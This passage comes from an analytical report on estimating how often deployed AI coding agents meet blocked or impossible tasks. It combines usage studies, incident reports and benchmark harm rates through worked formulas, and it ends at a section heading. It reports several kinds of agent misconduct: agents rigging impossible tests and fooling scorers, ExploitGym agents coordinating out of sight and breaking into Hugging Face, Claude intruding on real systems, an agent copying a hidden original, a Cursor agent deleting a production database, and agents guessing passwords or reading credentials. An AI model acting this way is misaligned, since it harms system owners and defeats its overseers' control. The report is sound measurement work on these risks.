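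Users' instructions also affect how often agents stop to ask. On tasks that required an action, agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops.

In one *PersonaCUABench* failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, which made the request impossible to fulfil because the website had data only for 2024. A classifier given only the question would probably label the request as underspecified rather than impossible.

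### How often sessions fail

Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), is about whole sessions and how they end. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average.

Claude classified each session by the kind of work that best described it. Fixing broken code made up 26% of sessions and writing new code 25%. Operating software, which includes deployment, configuration and monitoring, made up 17%, planning or exploring 14%, and data analysis or prose 13%. The remaining 5% were testing code and directing other agents.

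Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Deploying a program usually requires access to systems outside the project folder, so blocked tasks may have become more common. The study didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to check a frequency weight before reusing it the following year.

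A classifier read each transcript and labeled the session as succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or having no clear goal. Anthropic left the sessions with no clear goal, about 7.7% of the total, out of its analysis of success. Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. After adjustment for differences in the work, sessions with novices were at least partly successful 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher. The outright failure rates were therefore about 23% for novices and 8% to 9% for the other users.

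None of the four outcomes separates infeasible requests from other failures. A session counts as failed whether the model was too weak, the user gave up, a password was missing or the request contradicted itself. Novices may fail more often partly because they request impossible tasks, or because they struggle to steer the agent through feasible ones.

The share of blocked and impossible tasks can be higher than the failure rate, because some sessions with such tasks are not counted as failures. A user can supply a missing password or drop a contradictory requirement, and the session then succeeds. A session with several requests can also count as a partial success even though one of them was impossible.

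Cheating could hide impossible tasks even under Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, which requires at least one hard sign that the work was done, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, and those of users rated intermediate or higher met it 28% to 33% of the time. An agent that rigs a contradictory test, as many did in *ImpossibleBench*, also produces a passing test, so the classifier could record the session as a verified success unless it detected the cheating.

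Blocked and impossible tasks may be more common in abandoned sessions. Anthropic counts a session as abandoned if it ran into clear trouble, failed and produced no code. This happened in 19% of troubled sessions with novices and 5% to 7% of those with other users. These percentages don't show how often sessions are abandoned overall. They also don't distinguish an agent that correctly refused to start an impossible task from one that tried and failed, since both would produce no code.

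### What OpenAI reports about Codex

OpenAI's published figures mainly describe how much people use its coding agent and how large their requests are. For *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI used a language model to estimate how long a person would need to do the work that individual users requested. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one estimated to take more than eight hours. These are percentages of users, not requests, so a single large request is enough for a user to be counted, however many small ones they made.

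A longer task usually involves more files, services and permissions, any of which can be unavailable. If requests keep getting longer, the share that meets an obstacle could rise even if each step is as likely to work as before. OpenAI gives no figure for how often requests meet an obstacle.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring when agents need help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure covers work by OpenAI's research organisation between January and July 2026 and excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome. Because it includes only successful tasks, it omits those that stayed blocked and the impossible ones that the agent reported and left undone. An intervention could also be anything from supplying a login to correcting a poor choice of method.

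Figures from inside an AI company may not apply elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an OpenAI paper on Codex, describes the company as an unusually favourable setting, where staff know the models well and workflows are close to the systems being developed. It adds that use in other organisations may depend on local permissions and security requirements. Agents in those organisations may well be blocked more often than agents at OpenAI.

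How often agents meet obstacles can change suddenly, even within one company. On July 20, 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. Research teams had to reconfigure their workflows. An agent given the same assignments before and after that date could have met very different numbers of obstacles, so any percentage used as a frequency weight needs a date and a description of the security settings.

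### Irreversible actions and human involvement

Usage data are better evidence of how severe harm could be than of how often tasks are blocked. In Anthropic's sample of API traffic, about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure is most useful as a sign that agents can usually repair their mistakes, provided somebody notices them. It is not a harm rate, because most emails to customers are presumably what the user wanted, and reading a protected password can be harmful without changing anything that would need to be undone.

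The share of requests that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the share of actions that are irreversible. If each request involved ten actions, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 8% of requests would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain products, such as agents that send messages all day, which would lower that figure. The estimate also combines the ten actions per request from Claude Code with the 0.8% from customers' own agents.

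Anthropic's sampling method also overrepresents long chains of small actions, because an agent that edits files hundreds of times contributes far more tool calls than one that makes a single payment. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls.

Human involvement affects how severe harm can become and which laboratory harm rate is appropriate. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, but was nearly always right when it classified them as having none. At least 27% of calls therefore had no visible human involvement, although customers may review some of that work later, outside Anthropic's view. This minimum was 33% for highly complex tasks and 13% for the simplest.

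A person supervising an agent doesn't necessarily check each action before it happens. New Claude Code users let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. These users can still answer a question about a missing password, but they may not stop Claude from trying to guess it.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't see the conversations behind any of these figures, so they can't check whether Claude stopped for good reason or relabel the failed sessions by type of task. Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications only against internal data. In the session study, automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the labels describe the type of work correctly, but no such record shows whether a request was feasible.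 Anthropic also reports that its classifiers in general agree with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which could be anything from just over half to nearly all.

The published data may also omit rare problems because Anthropic's system protects privacy by dropping groups of API actions that involve too few tool calls or customers. A kind of obstacle that affects only a few companies would be missing even if those companies meet it often.

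The usage data provide the least information about blocked and impossible tasks for agents that work unattended, with nobody to ask. Anthropic's session study excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The API sample includes unattended agents, but only as isolated tool calls.

Anthropic has published the prompts it used to rate risk and human involvement, so outsiders could check how accurate the labels are by running the prompts on public sessions and comparing the results with human judgments. Only the developers can find out whether private traffic contains more blocked tasks than public projects do. Anthropic already has a classifier that reads whole sessions and assigns an outcome, so it could start by adding an outcome for requests that could not be completed as asked.

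## What incident reports can say about frequency

Incident reports often include details that usage data leave out, such as the agent's task and what blocked it. But people write these reports only when something has gone wrong. Suppose ten companies report that an agent did damage after losing access to a server. A hundred other agents may have lost access and simply stopped, or a million may have. Without that denominator, we can't tell from the ten reports how common blocked tasks are or how often they lead to harm.

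### Incidents in testing and training

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a specified vulnerability and must exploit it to obtain a hidden piece of text.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI let outside researchers examine. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, which the setup should have prevented, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, because nobody could break into the program through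 the specified vulnerability. Many were confident that no honest solution existed, so they tried to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The test's creators did not intend to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability is usable. Matter describes the tasks as impossible under the agents' configuration, which would make them blocked tasks. METR's description fits the definition of an impossible task better, since no extra permission would have made the vulnerability usable.

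OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports the link. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of the 198 may be possible but too hard for current models, so the share of impossible tasks could be well below 22%.

The same report describes two smaller cases from training. In one, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through another internal service. This task was blocked, because the agent could have finished it with access to the files. In the other case, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own results with those of a hidden original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that the task was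 infeasible, so it was probably solvable without copying.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude to break into a fictional target and stated that Claude had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had given Claude internet access, and it mostly mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

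The six runs belong to three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude had difficulty reaching its fictional target and then found a real company with the same name online. These tasks were probably blocked, although Anthropic does not explain what caused the difficulty.
- In one run, Claude could not reach its target at all, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one of them. This task was probably blocked too.
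- In one run, Claude published a harmful software package that ended up running on 15 real systems. Anthropic's account does not establish whether Claude could have reached its goal inside the test, so the type is unknown.

All six tasks were also underspecified, because the instructions set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

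### A case from ordinary use

In April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, without stopping to ask for help. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the cloud provider's system allowed the same request to wipe the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

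The task was probably blocked, since a person could have supplied the right credentials. But the agent might have been able to fix the mismatch legitimately with the access it had, which would make the task solvable. The evidence is weak either way because, as Futurism points out, the founder's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of what went wrong. A model's explanation of its earlier actions may be wrong.

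PocketOS is the only one of these cases that began with a customer's request. The others show that infeasible tasks can lead to serious harm, but they are poor evidence of how often users assign such tasks. The 22% of unsolved tasks reflects the design of ExploitGym, whose creators wanted hard problems. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards its customers get and gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the instructions and harness from the commercial version of Codex could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level.

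The training cases show that blocked tasks often arise by accident. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and small misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every training task can be solved as intended. Customers' systems have these kinds of faults too, but nobody can infer their frequency from OpenAI's experience.

### Bugs in the coding tools

Bug reports are a larger and less dramatic record of failures. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied user reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The three public trackers held 26,675 issues, of which 6,051 were closed bug reports. They removed duplicates, obsolete issues, developers' test entries and reports caused by users' mistakes or configuration errors. That left 3,864 bugs: 2,343 for Claude Code, 1,192 for Codex and 329 for Gemini CLI.

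They labelled each bug by type, root cause, symptom and location in the tool. About 67% of the bugs stopped a core function from working properly, and 1.7% were security bugs. The most common root causes were errors in connecting to other services (21.4%) and faulty configuration or setup (15.9%). The labels closest to blocked tasks and harmful actions were much rarer.

| Label | Bugs | Share of all bugs |
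|---|---|---|
| Root cause: any permission or security problem | 160 | 4.1% |
| Root cause: insufficient permissions (part of the 160) | 85 | 2.2% |
| Root cause: security restrictions (part of the 160) | 48 | 1.2% |
| Symptom: permission or authorisation failure | 56 | 1.5% |
| Symptom: changes beyond what the user asked for | 38 | 1.0% |

None of these percentages can serve as a frequency weight. Because the researchers removed duplicates, a permission bug that affected thousands of users counts once, the same as a bug that affected one. They also removed configuration errors by users, which are an obvious source of blocked tasks. If a developer gives an agent a read-only folder by mistake, the tool has no bug, so a report about the mistake should not be in the sample.

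The 1.0% also doesn't measure how often agents exceed their instructions, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, users rarely report a model's ordinary mistakes as bugs. But each bug is labeled with both a cause and a symptom, and the data are public, so anyone could check how many of the 38 bugs with unrequested changes stemmed from a permission problem. That would give the share of harmful cases in which something had blocked the agent, at least for faults in these tools.

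### How incident collections describe the cause

Two public collections cover incidents with AI systems more broadly. The AI Incident Database groups news reports by event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that labels events as incidents if harm has occurred and as hazards if it could occur. Both rely on published accounts, so they miss events that nobody publicises. The OECD's labels don't indicate whether the agent's task was feasible, so an analyst has to work that out from the description.

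Different descriptions of the same event can point to different types of task. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. An analyst who read only this summary would probably classify the task as solvable or underspecified. The same analyst would classify it as blocked after reading the article in the AI Incident Database, which mentions the credential mismatch.

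A stated cause can also be correct without answering the question. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but the unreachable targets help explain why it looked for them.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish the conditions and root cause of an incident. If they also recorded whether the agent could have completed its task legitimately, researchers could calculate what share of the collected incidents came from blocked or impossible tasks.

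### From a share of incidents to a frequency

The share of incidents that came from blocked tasks, *f*, can be used to estimate how common blocked tasks are, even when the total number of tasks is unknown. The calculation also requires *r*, the number of times more likely a blocked task is to cause an incident than any other task.

Let *w* be the frequency weight of blocked tasks and *h* the harm rate on all other tasks. The harm rate on blocked tasks is then *rh*. As a share of all runs, harmful runs on blocked tasks make up *wrh*, and harmful runs on other tasks make up (1 − *w*)*h*. The share of incidents from blocked tasks is therefore

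f = wrh / (wrh + (1 − w)h) = wr / (wr + 1 − w).

The harm rate *h* cancels out, which is why the calculation works without knowing how many runs were uneventful. Solving for *w* gives

w = f / (f + r(1 − f)).

If half of all incidents came from blocked tasks, and blocked tasks are five times as likely to cause harm as others, then the blocked share of runs is *w* = 0.5 / (0.5 + 2.5) = 1/6, or about 17%. For example, if 100 of 600 runs are blocked, harm rates of 5% for blocked runs and 1% for the rest produce five incidents in each group.

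The result depends heavily on both inputs, as these values of *w* show.

| Share of incidents from blocked tasks (*f*) | *r* = 2 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 2% |
| 75% | 60% | 38% | 6% |

The ExploitGym figures allow a test of the method because OpenAI knows how many tasks were unsolved. If a task's appearance on the message board is treated as an incident, *f* is 93% and *w* is 22%, so *r* must be about 47. Someone who knew only the 93% and guessed that *r* was 5 would conclude that 73% of the tasks were unsolved, more than three times the real share.

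The ratio of 47 compares how often agents discussed a task, not how often they did damage. It would be a mistake to apply it to other settings. Part of it may arise because an agent that solves its task has no further reason to look for help.

Laboratory experiments don't give a precise value for *r* either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues saw no unsafe requests in their runs without a fault, so their results are compatible with any *r* from about ten upwards. If *f* is 50%, an *r* of ten gives a *w* of 9%, and larger values bring *w* closer to zero. Even if *f* were known, these results would at best set an upper limit on *w*. That limit assumes that the ratio for attempted access to credentials also holds for the much more severe harm that reaches the news.

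Small numbers of incidents add further uncertainty. If two out of four randomly chosen incidents came from blocked tasks, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 93%. With *r* = 5, *w* would then lie between 1% and 73%. With 50 out of 100, *w* would lie between 12% and 23%, if the incidents are independent and *r* is exactly 5.

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and PocketOS are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate *f*. Investigators are most likely to mention that a task was infeasible when this helps to explain the harm. It is also unclear how to count the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, so their decisions were far from independent. Counting the 700 attackers as 700 incidents would let one unusual event determine the estimate.

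### When blocked cases are reported more often

The formula also assumes that incidents from blocked tasks are as likely to become public as others. Suppose people report them twice as often, say 20% of the time rather than 10%. If half of 100 reported incidents came from blocked tasks, there were actually 250 incidents from blocked tasks and 500 from other tasks. Blocked tasks then caused one third of all incidents, although they account for half of the reported ones.

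In general, if people report incidents from blocked tasks *b* times as often as others, *r* in the formula has to be replaced by *br*:

w = f / (f + br(1 − f)),

where *f* is now the share among reported incidents. With *f* = 0.5, *r* = 5 and *b* = 2, *w* falls from 1/6 to 1/11, or from 17% to 9%. If people instead report incidents from blocked tasks only half as often, *w* rises to 2/7, or 29%.

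There are reasons to expect *b* to be greater than one. A blocked agent often leaves its task unfinished, which gives someone a reason to read the log and discover what else it did. When an agent completes a solvable task but also does damage, the user may never read the log. An agent that breaks through a barrier also makes a better news story than one that merely deletes the wrong file.

Published cases also influence which other cases people find. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure and looked specifically for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. It managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these incidents would probably have remained unknown, and many incidents of kinds that nobody has searched for may still be unknown.

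Classification mistakes can instead make the estimate of *f* too low, for example if a summary describes a blocked task as a misunderstanding, as the OECD's entry on PocketOS may do. Nobody has measured *b* or the rate of such mistakes for incidents with coding agents, so an analyst would have to try a range of values.

### What a denominator adds

Unlike most incident reports, Anthropic's review gives the number of runs it covered. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. Because those six runs come from only three separate incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of that to three times as high.

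When the total number of runs is known, *w* can be estimated without *r*. It equals the share of all runs that were both blocked and harmful, divided by the harm rate on blocked tasks. If five of Anthropic's six runs were on blocked tasks, that share is 0.0035%. If 1% of blocked runs ended in an intrusion like these, about 0.35% of all runs were blocked. If only 0.1% did, the figure is 3.5%. Both harm rates are hypothetical, and the real one would depend on how many runs had an open internet connection. Anthropic has the transcripts, so it could instead count the runs in which Claude could not reach its target.

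To do the same for the PocketOS case, one would need to know how many Cursor agents ran into a credential problem during the same period, including those that stopped and asked.

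## How to combine task frequencies with laboratory harm rates

Most incident reports don't count uneventful runs, so anyone estimating harm from deployed agents usually has to take task frequencies from usage records and harm rates from experiments. Multiplying each frequency by the matching harm rate and adding the results is simple, but it is much harder to make sure that both numbers describe the same tasks, counted in the same way.

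### The calculation step by step

1. Choose one unit of count, such as the run, for both the weights and the harm rates.
2. Choose types of task that both the usage records and the experiments can recognise, with a rule that puts each task into exactly one type.
3. Estimate the frequency weight *w* of each type from a sample of deployed work.
4. Find the harm rate *h* for each type, from an experiment with a similar model, harness and instructions.
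5. Multiply *w* by *h* for each type and add up the products. The total is the expected deployment harm rate, *R*.
6. Repeat the sum for each kind of harm, or combine the kinds with severity weights that readers can see and change.

Even within one experiment, the harm rate can depend on whether prompts or responses are counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude 2 answered each of 328 prompts five times. Anthropic reported that four prompts (1.2%) had led to a harmful response. A rate per response would better reflect what users receive, but outsiders can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

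The types can only be as specific as the less detailed source allows. In *ImpasseBench*, for example, all six persistent barriers have to share one harm rate.

Epidemiologists call this calculation direct standardisation. A town with many retired people can have a higher death rate than a younger town even if its residents are healthier at every age. To compare the towns fairly, epidemiologists apply each town's death rate for each age group to the same standard population. In the weighted sum, task types replace age groups, and deployed work is the standard population.

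AI researchers already do this with benchmark scores. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers corrected a set of puzzles, which changed the number of each kind. To make the old results comparable, they weighted the old accuracy for each kind by the number of puzzles of that kind in the corrected set. They call the comparison approximate because they did not rerun the old models on the corrected puzzles. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends replacing equal task weights in benchmarks with weights taken from deployment.

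### An example with persistent barriers

In *ImpasseBench*, agents made an unsafe request in 3.89% of runs after they had enough evidence of a persistent barrier, and in 0.68% when they had an escalation tool. The table applies these rates to three assumed frequencies, treating each session as one run.

| Assumed share of sessions that meet a persistent barrier | Sessions per million with an unsafe request, no escalation tool | The same, with the tool |
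|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 195 | 34 |
| 2% | 778 | 136 |
| 5% | 1,945 | 340 |

The observational evidence doesn't narrow these frequencies much. Anthropic's data suggest, very roughly, that Claude Code asks for access in 0.4% to 2.0% of turns. If each session has four independent turns, about 1.6% to 7.8% of sessions would contain at least one such request. At Meta, about 0.8% of runs had both a hint and a technical fault. Strict security settings blocked 7.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks.

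None of these figures measures how often agents meet the barriers in *ImpasseBench*, which do not include a missing login. Users also resolve many requests for access by typing a password before the agent gets stuck. But a count of requests omits blocked agents that never ask. The true share could be below 0.5% or above 5%.

The estimate depends even more on the model than on the frequency chosen. The pooled rate of 3.89% gives the eight models roughly equal weight. If 2% of sessions meet a barrier, the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash implies about 3,600 unsafe sessions per million, while the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 implies about 110. A company that uses several models should weight each model's rate by its share of sessions.

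The total also hides differences between kinds of harm. The table below applies a frequency of 2% to the counts reported by Chen, Zhao and colleagues. Some runs contained more than one kind of request, so the rows add up to more than the totals above.

| Unsafe request | Sessions per million, no tool | Sessions per million, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 515 | 66 |
| Trying to read protected credentials | 365 | 52 |
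| Using the test configuration to swap in replacement code | 23 | 23 |

The tool prevents 84% of the harm if all three kinds count equally, but only 57% if swapping in code counts as 20 times as bad as either of the others. Neither weighting is correct in general, so an estimate should include the separate counts along with any combined figure. These counts are of attempts, so they overstate the number of actual break-ins.

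### Weighting individual runs

Importance weighting gives the same result by a different route. Instead of calculating a harm rate for each type, one gives each test run a weight:

weight of a run = share of its type in deployment ÷ share of its type in the test

The average of harm over all runs, with these weights, is the expected deployment harm rate.

For example, *ImpasseBench* includes 5,160 runs without an escalation tool, of which 4,344 (84.2%) have a persistent barrier and 816 (15.8%) have no fault. Suppose the shares in deployment are 2% and 98%. Each run with a barrier then gets a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.842, or about 0.024, and each run without a fault gets 0.98 ÷ 0.158, or about 6.2. The 166 unsafe runs have a combined weight of 3.94, which divided by 5,160 gives 764 per million. This rate is slightly below 778 because it includes the few runs in which the agent never gathered enough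 evidence of the barrier.

The estimate is fragile because a run without a fault counts about 260 times as much as a run with a barrier. A single unsafe request in the 816 runs without a fault would have added about 1,200 per million to the estimate, more than all 166 unsafe runs combined. Researchers can test a much larger share of blocked tasks than users bring, since the weights correct for this, but they still need many ordinary tasks.

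The same correction works for features other than task type. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in different styles, using a method that risked losing more of the hard questions than the easy ones. It measured each question's difficulty by the average score of all the models, then restored each difficulty level to its original share. *ImpasseBench* could need a similar adjustment, because it takes 34 tasks from each of three groups defined by the size of the known fix. If most real requests need only small fixes, and harm is more common when the fix is larger, the pooled harm rate will be too high.

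### When the tests leave out a type of task

Importance weighting fails if a task type occurs in deployment but never in the test. The type's test share is then zero, so its weight is undefined, and there are no runs to apply it to. The weighted sum has the same problem because the type's harm rate is missing, and treating that rate as zero would be a serious mistake.

Kaur shows how bad this mistake can be, using an agent that is harmful only on a group of tasks that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of the deployed work. The agent can pass every test and still do harm nearly every time someone uses it. Without an assumption linking the test to deployment, a test with no harmful runs sets no upper limit on deployed harm, however many runs it includes.

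The frequency of the untested tasks still limits how many harmful sessions they can add. If they make up 1% of sessions, their harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so they add between 0 and 10,000 harmful sessions per million. That range is much wider than the difference between any two figures in the first table. If there is good reason to think their harm rate is below 10%, the upper end falls to 1,000.

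The PocketOS incident shows that both the task and the harm can fall outside what a test covers. The Cursor agent ran into mismatched credentials and deleted a live database. *ImpasseBench* does not include mismatched credentials among its faults, and deleting a database is not one of its five unsafe requests.

Researchers can check how closely test material resembles real use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests to chatbots, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, by two measures of text similarity. This is to be expected, because ordinary users seldom ask for anything harmful. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

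Tasks of the right type can also be unrealistic. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a simple classifier labelled only 14.8% of the original test prompts as similar to deployment, and 26.4% after rewriting. Both percentages depend on the classifier's threshold, and the study used prompts rather than long agent sessions. Still, if a model can distinguish a test from real work, its harm rate in the test may be lower or higher than in deployment.

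### How large the error can be

Errors in the weight and the harm rate both carry over to their product. If the two errors are independent and fairly small, their squares add up:

(relative error of *w* × *h*)² ≈ (relative error of *w*)² + (relative error of *h*)²

The 3.89% comes from 4,271 runs. If these were independent, its standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, or 7.6% of its value. Suppose the task frequency is 2% with a standard error of one percentage point, or 50% of its value. The relative error of the product is then √(0.50² + 0.076²), or about 51%. Measuring the frequency more precisely would therefore improve the estimate much more than running many more experiments, which would barely change it.

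The formula is less suitable when an estimate could be several times too high or too low. An alternative is to add the squares of the logarithms of the uncertainty factors, take the square root, and exponentiate the result. If the weight is uncertain by a factor of three and the harm rate by a factor of two, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.7.

Errors in the weight *w* and the harm rate are not always independent. If an analyst counts every brief permission error as a blocked task, *w* goes up, but the true harm rate for this broader category goes down because many of these tasks are harmless. Multiplying the broader weight by a harm rate for lasting barriers would make the product too high.

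If *n* independent runs all turn out harmless, the upper limit on the true harm rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This is because the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true harm rate, and this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For the 816 runs without a fault in *ImpasseBench*, the limit is 0.37%.

Ordinary tasks may make up nearly all deployed work. If they account for 98% of sessions, even a harm rate of 0.37% would mean about 3,600 harmful sessions per million. Adding the 778 from persistent barriers gives a total between 778, if ordinary tasks cause no harm, and about 4,400. Lowering the limit for ordinary tasks to 778 would take about 3,800 harmless runs, and lowering it to a tenth of that would take about 38,000.

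The upper limits are higher for individual models. Each one had only 102 runs without a fault, so its harm rate on those tasks could be as high as 2.9%, or about 28,000 harmful sessions per million. The two Qwen models also made no unsafe requests in their 543 runs with persistent barriers, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.55%.

Kaur gives a standard correction for runs that are not independent. It divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. Here, eight models worked on each task, so *m* is 8. If *ρ* is 0.1, which is only an assumption, the 816 runs would count as 480 independent runs, and the limit would rise from 0.37% to about 0.6%. Kaur warns that this correction is a rough approximation and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

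A result of zero also does little to distinguish between low rates. Suppose someone considers harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely. After 816 harmless runs, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 40%.

When a weight is known only as a range, *R* has a range too. With two types of task, *R* changes in a straight line with *w*, so its limits are its values at the two ends of *w*'s range. With more types, *R* is highest when the most harmful types get as much weight as their ranges allow, and lowest when they get as little as possible.

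In an invented example, the harm rates are 0.1% for solvable tasks, 0.5% for underspecified ones and 4% for blocked ones. Underspecified tasks make up 13% to 38% of the work, blocked tasks 0.5% to 5%, and solvable tasks the rest. The expected deployment harm rate is then between 0.17% and 0.45%. Uncertainty about the share of blocked tasks accounts for 0.18 of the 0.28 percentage points between these limits, even though the range for underspecified tasks is much wider. Further measurement should therefore start with how often blocked tasks occur.

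### The chance of at least one harmful session

For harm that someone can easily undo, the expected number of cases is usually enough. For severe harm, people may want to know the chance that it happens at all. In *N* independent tasks, the chance of at least one harmful case is

1 − (1 − *R*)^*N*

The table uses the estimates for a frequency of 2% and counts only the harm from persistent barriers.

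| Number of sessions | No escalation tool (*R* = 0.0778%) | With the tool (*R* = 0.0136%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 13% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 74% |

With the tool, the rate of unsafe sessions is less than a fifth as high. For a company with 10,000 sessions, the expected number falls from about eight to between one and two, so the company would still probably see at least one.

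Barriers are probably concentrated in certain organisations, which makes the formula inaccurate for a typical one. Suppose half of all organisations never meet a persistent barrier and the other half meet one in 4% of sessions. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one unsafe request in 1,000 sessions is zero in the first half and 79% in the second. The average chance across all organisations is therefore 39% rather than 54%.

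### When a few unusual tasks carry most of the risk

A harm rate is an average over tasks, and a small test can easily miss the tasks that cause most of the harm. Suppose ten of 10,000 tasks lead to harm half the time and the rest never do. The average harm rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of including none of the ten, so the tester would most likely see no harm, however often the agent repeated those 100 tasks. The formula for at least one case still works if deployed tasks are drawn at random, but it requires the correct *R*, which the tester does not know.

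Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem by measuring risk separately for each request. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For a known set of *n* requests with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one such response is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

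This can be high even if every single probability is low. To predict the risk from more requests than they could test, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They measured the elicitation probability of each request in a small sample, even if the behaviour was too rare to appear in a single response.
2. They took the ten highest probabilities and converted each into a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
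4. They extended the line to predict, for example, the riskiest request in 100,000 from a sample of 1,000.

The line works because the highest values in many kinds of random data follow a regular pattern. The researchers tested it on model-written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. With 1,000 test requests, their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

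The method could improve the estimated harm rate for a single type of task. For example, if 2% of a million sessions meet a persistent barrier, one would test a sample of such tasks and extend the forecast to all 20,000 sessions. This requires an elicitation probability for each sampled task, which for agents means running each task many times. Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran each combination of model, task, fault and tool setting only once, so their results can't show whether a model with a 4% harm rate is slightly risky on every task or very risky on a few.

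Forecasting from a sample does not solve the problem of missing types. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and deployed requests come from the same distribution. They also tested single responses and multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown how well the method works for agents that take dozens of actions.

### The frequency at which two models swap rank

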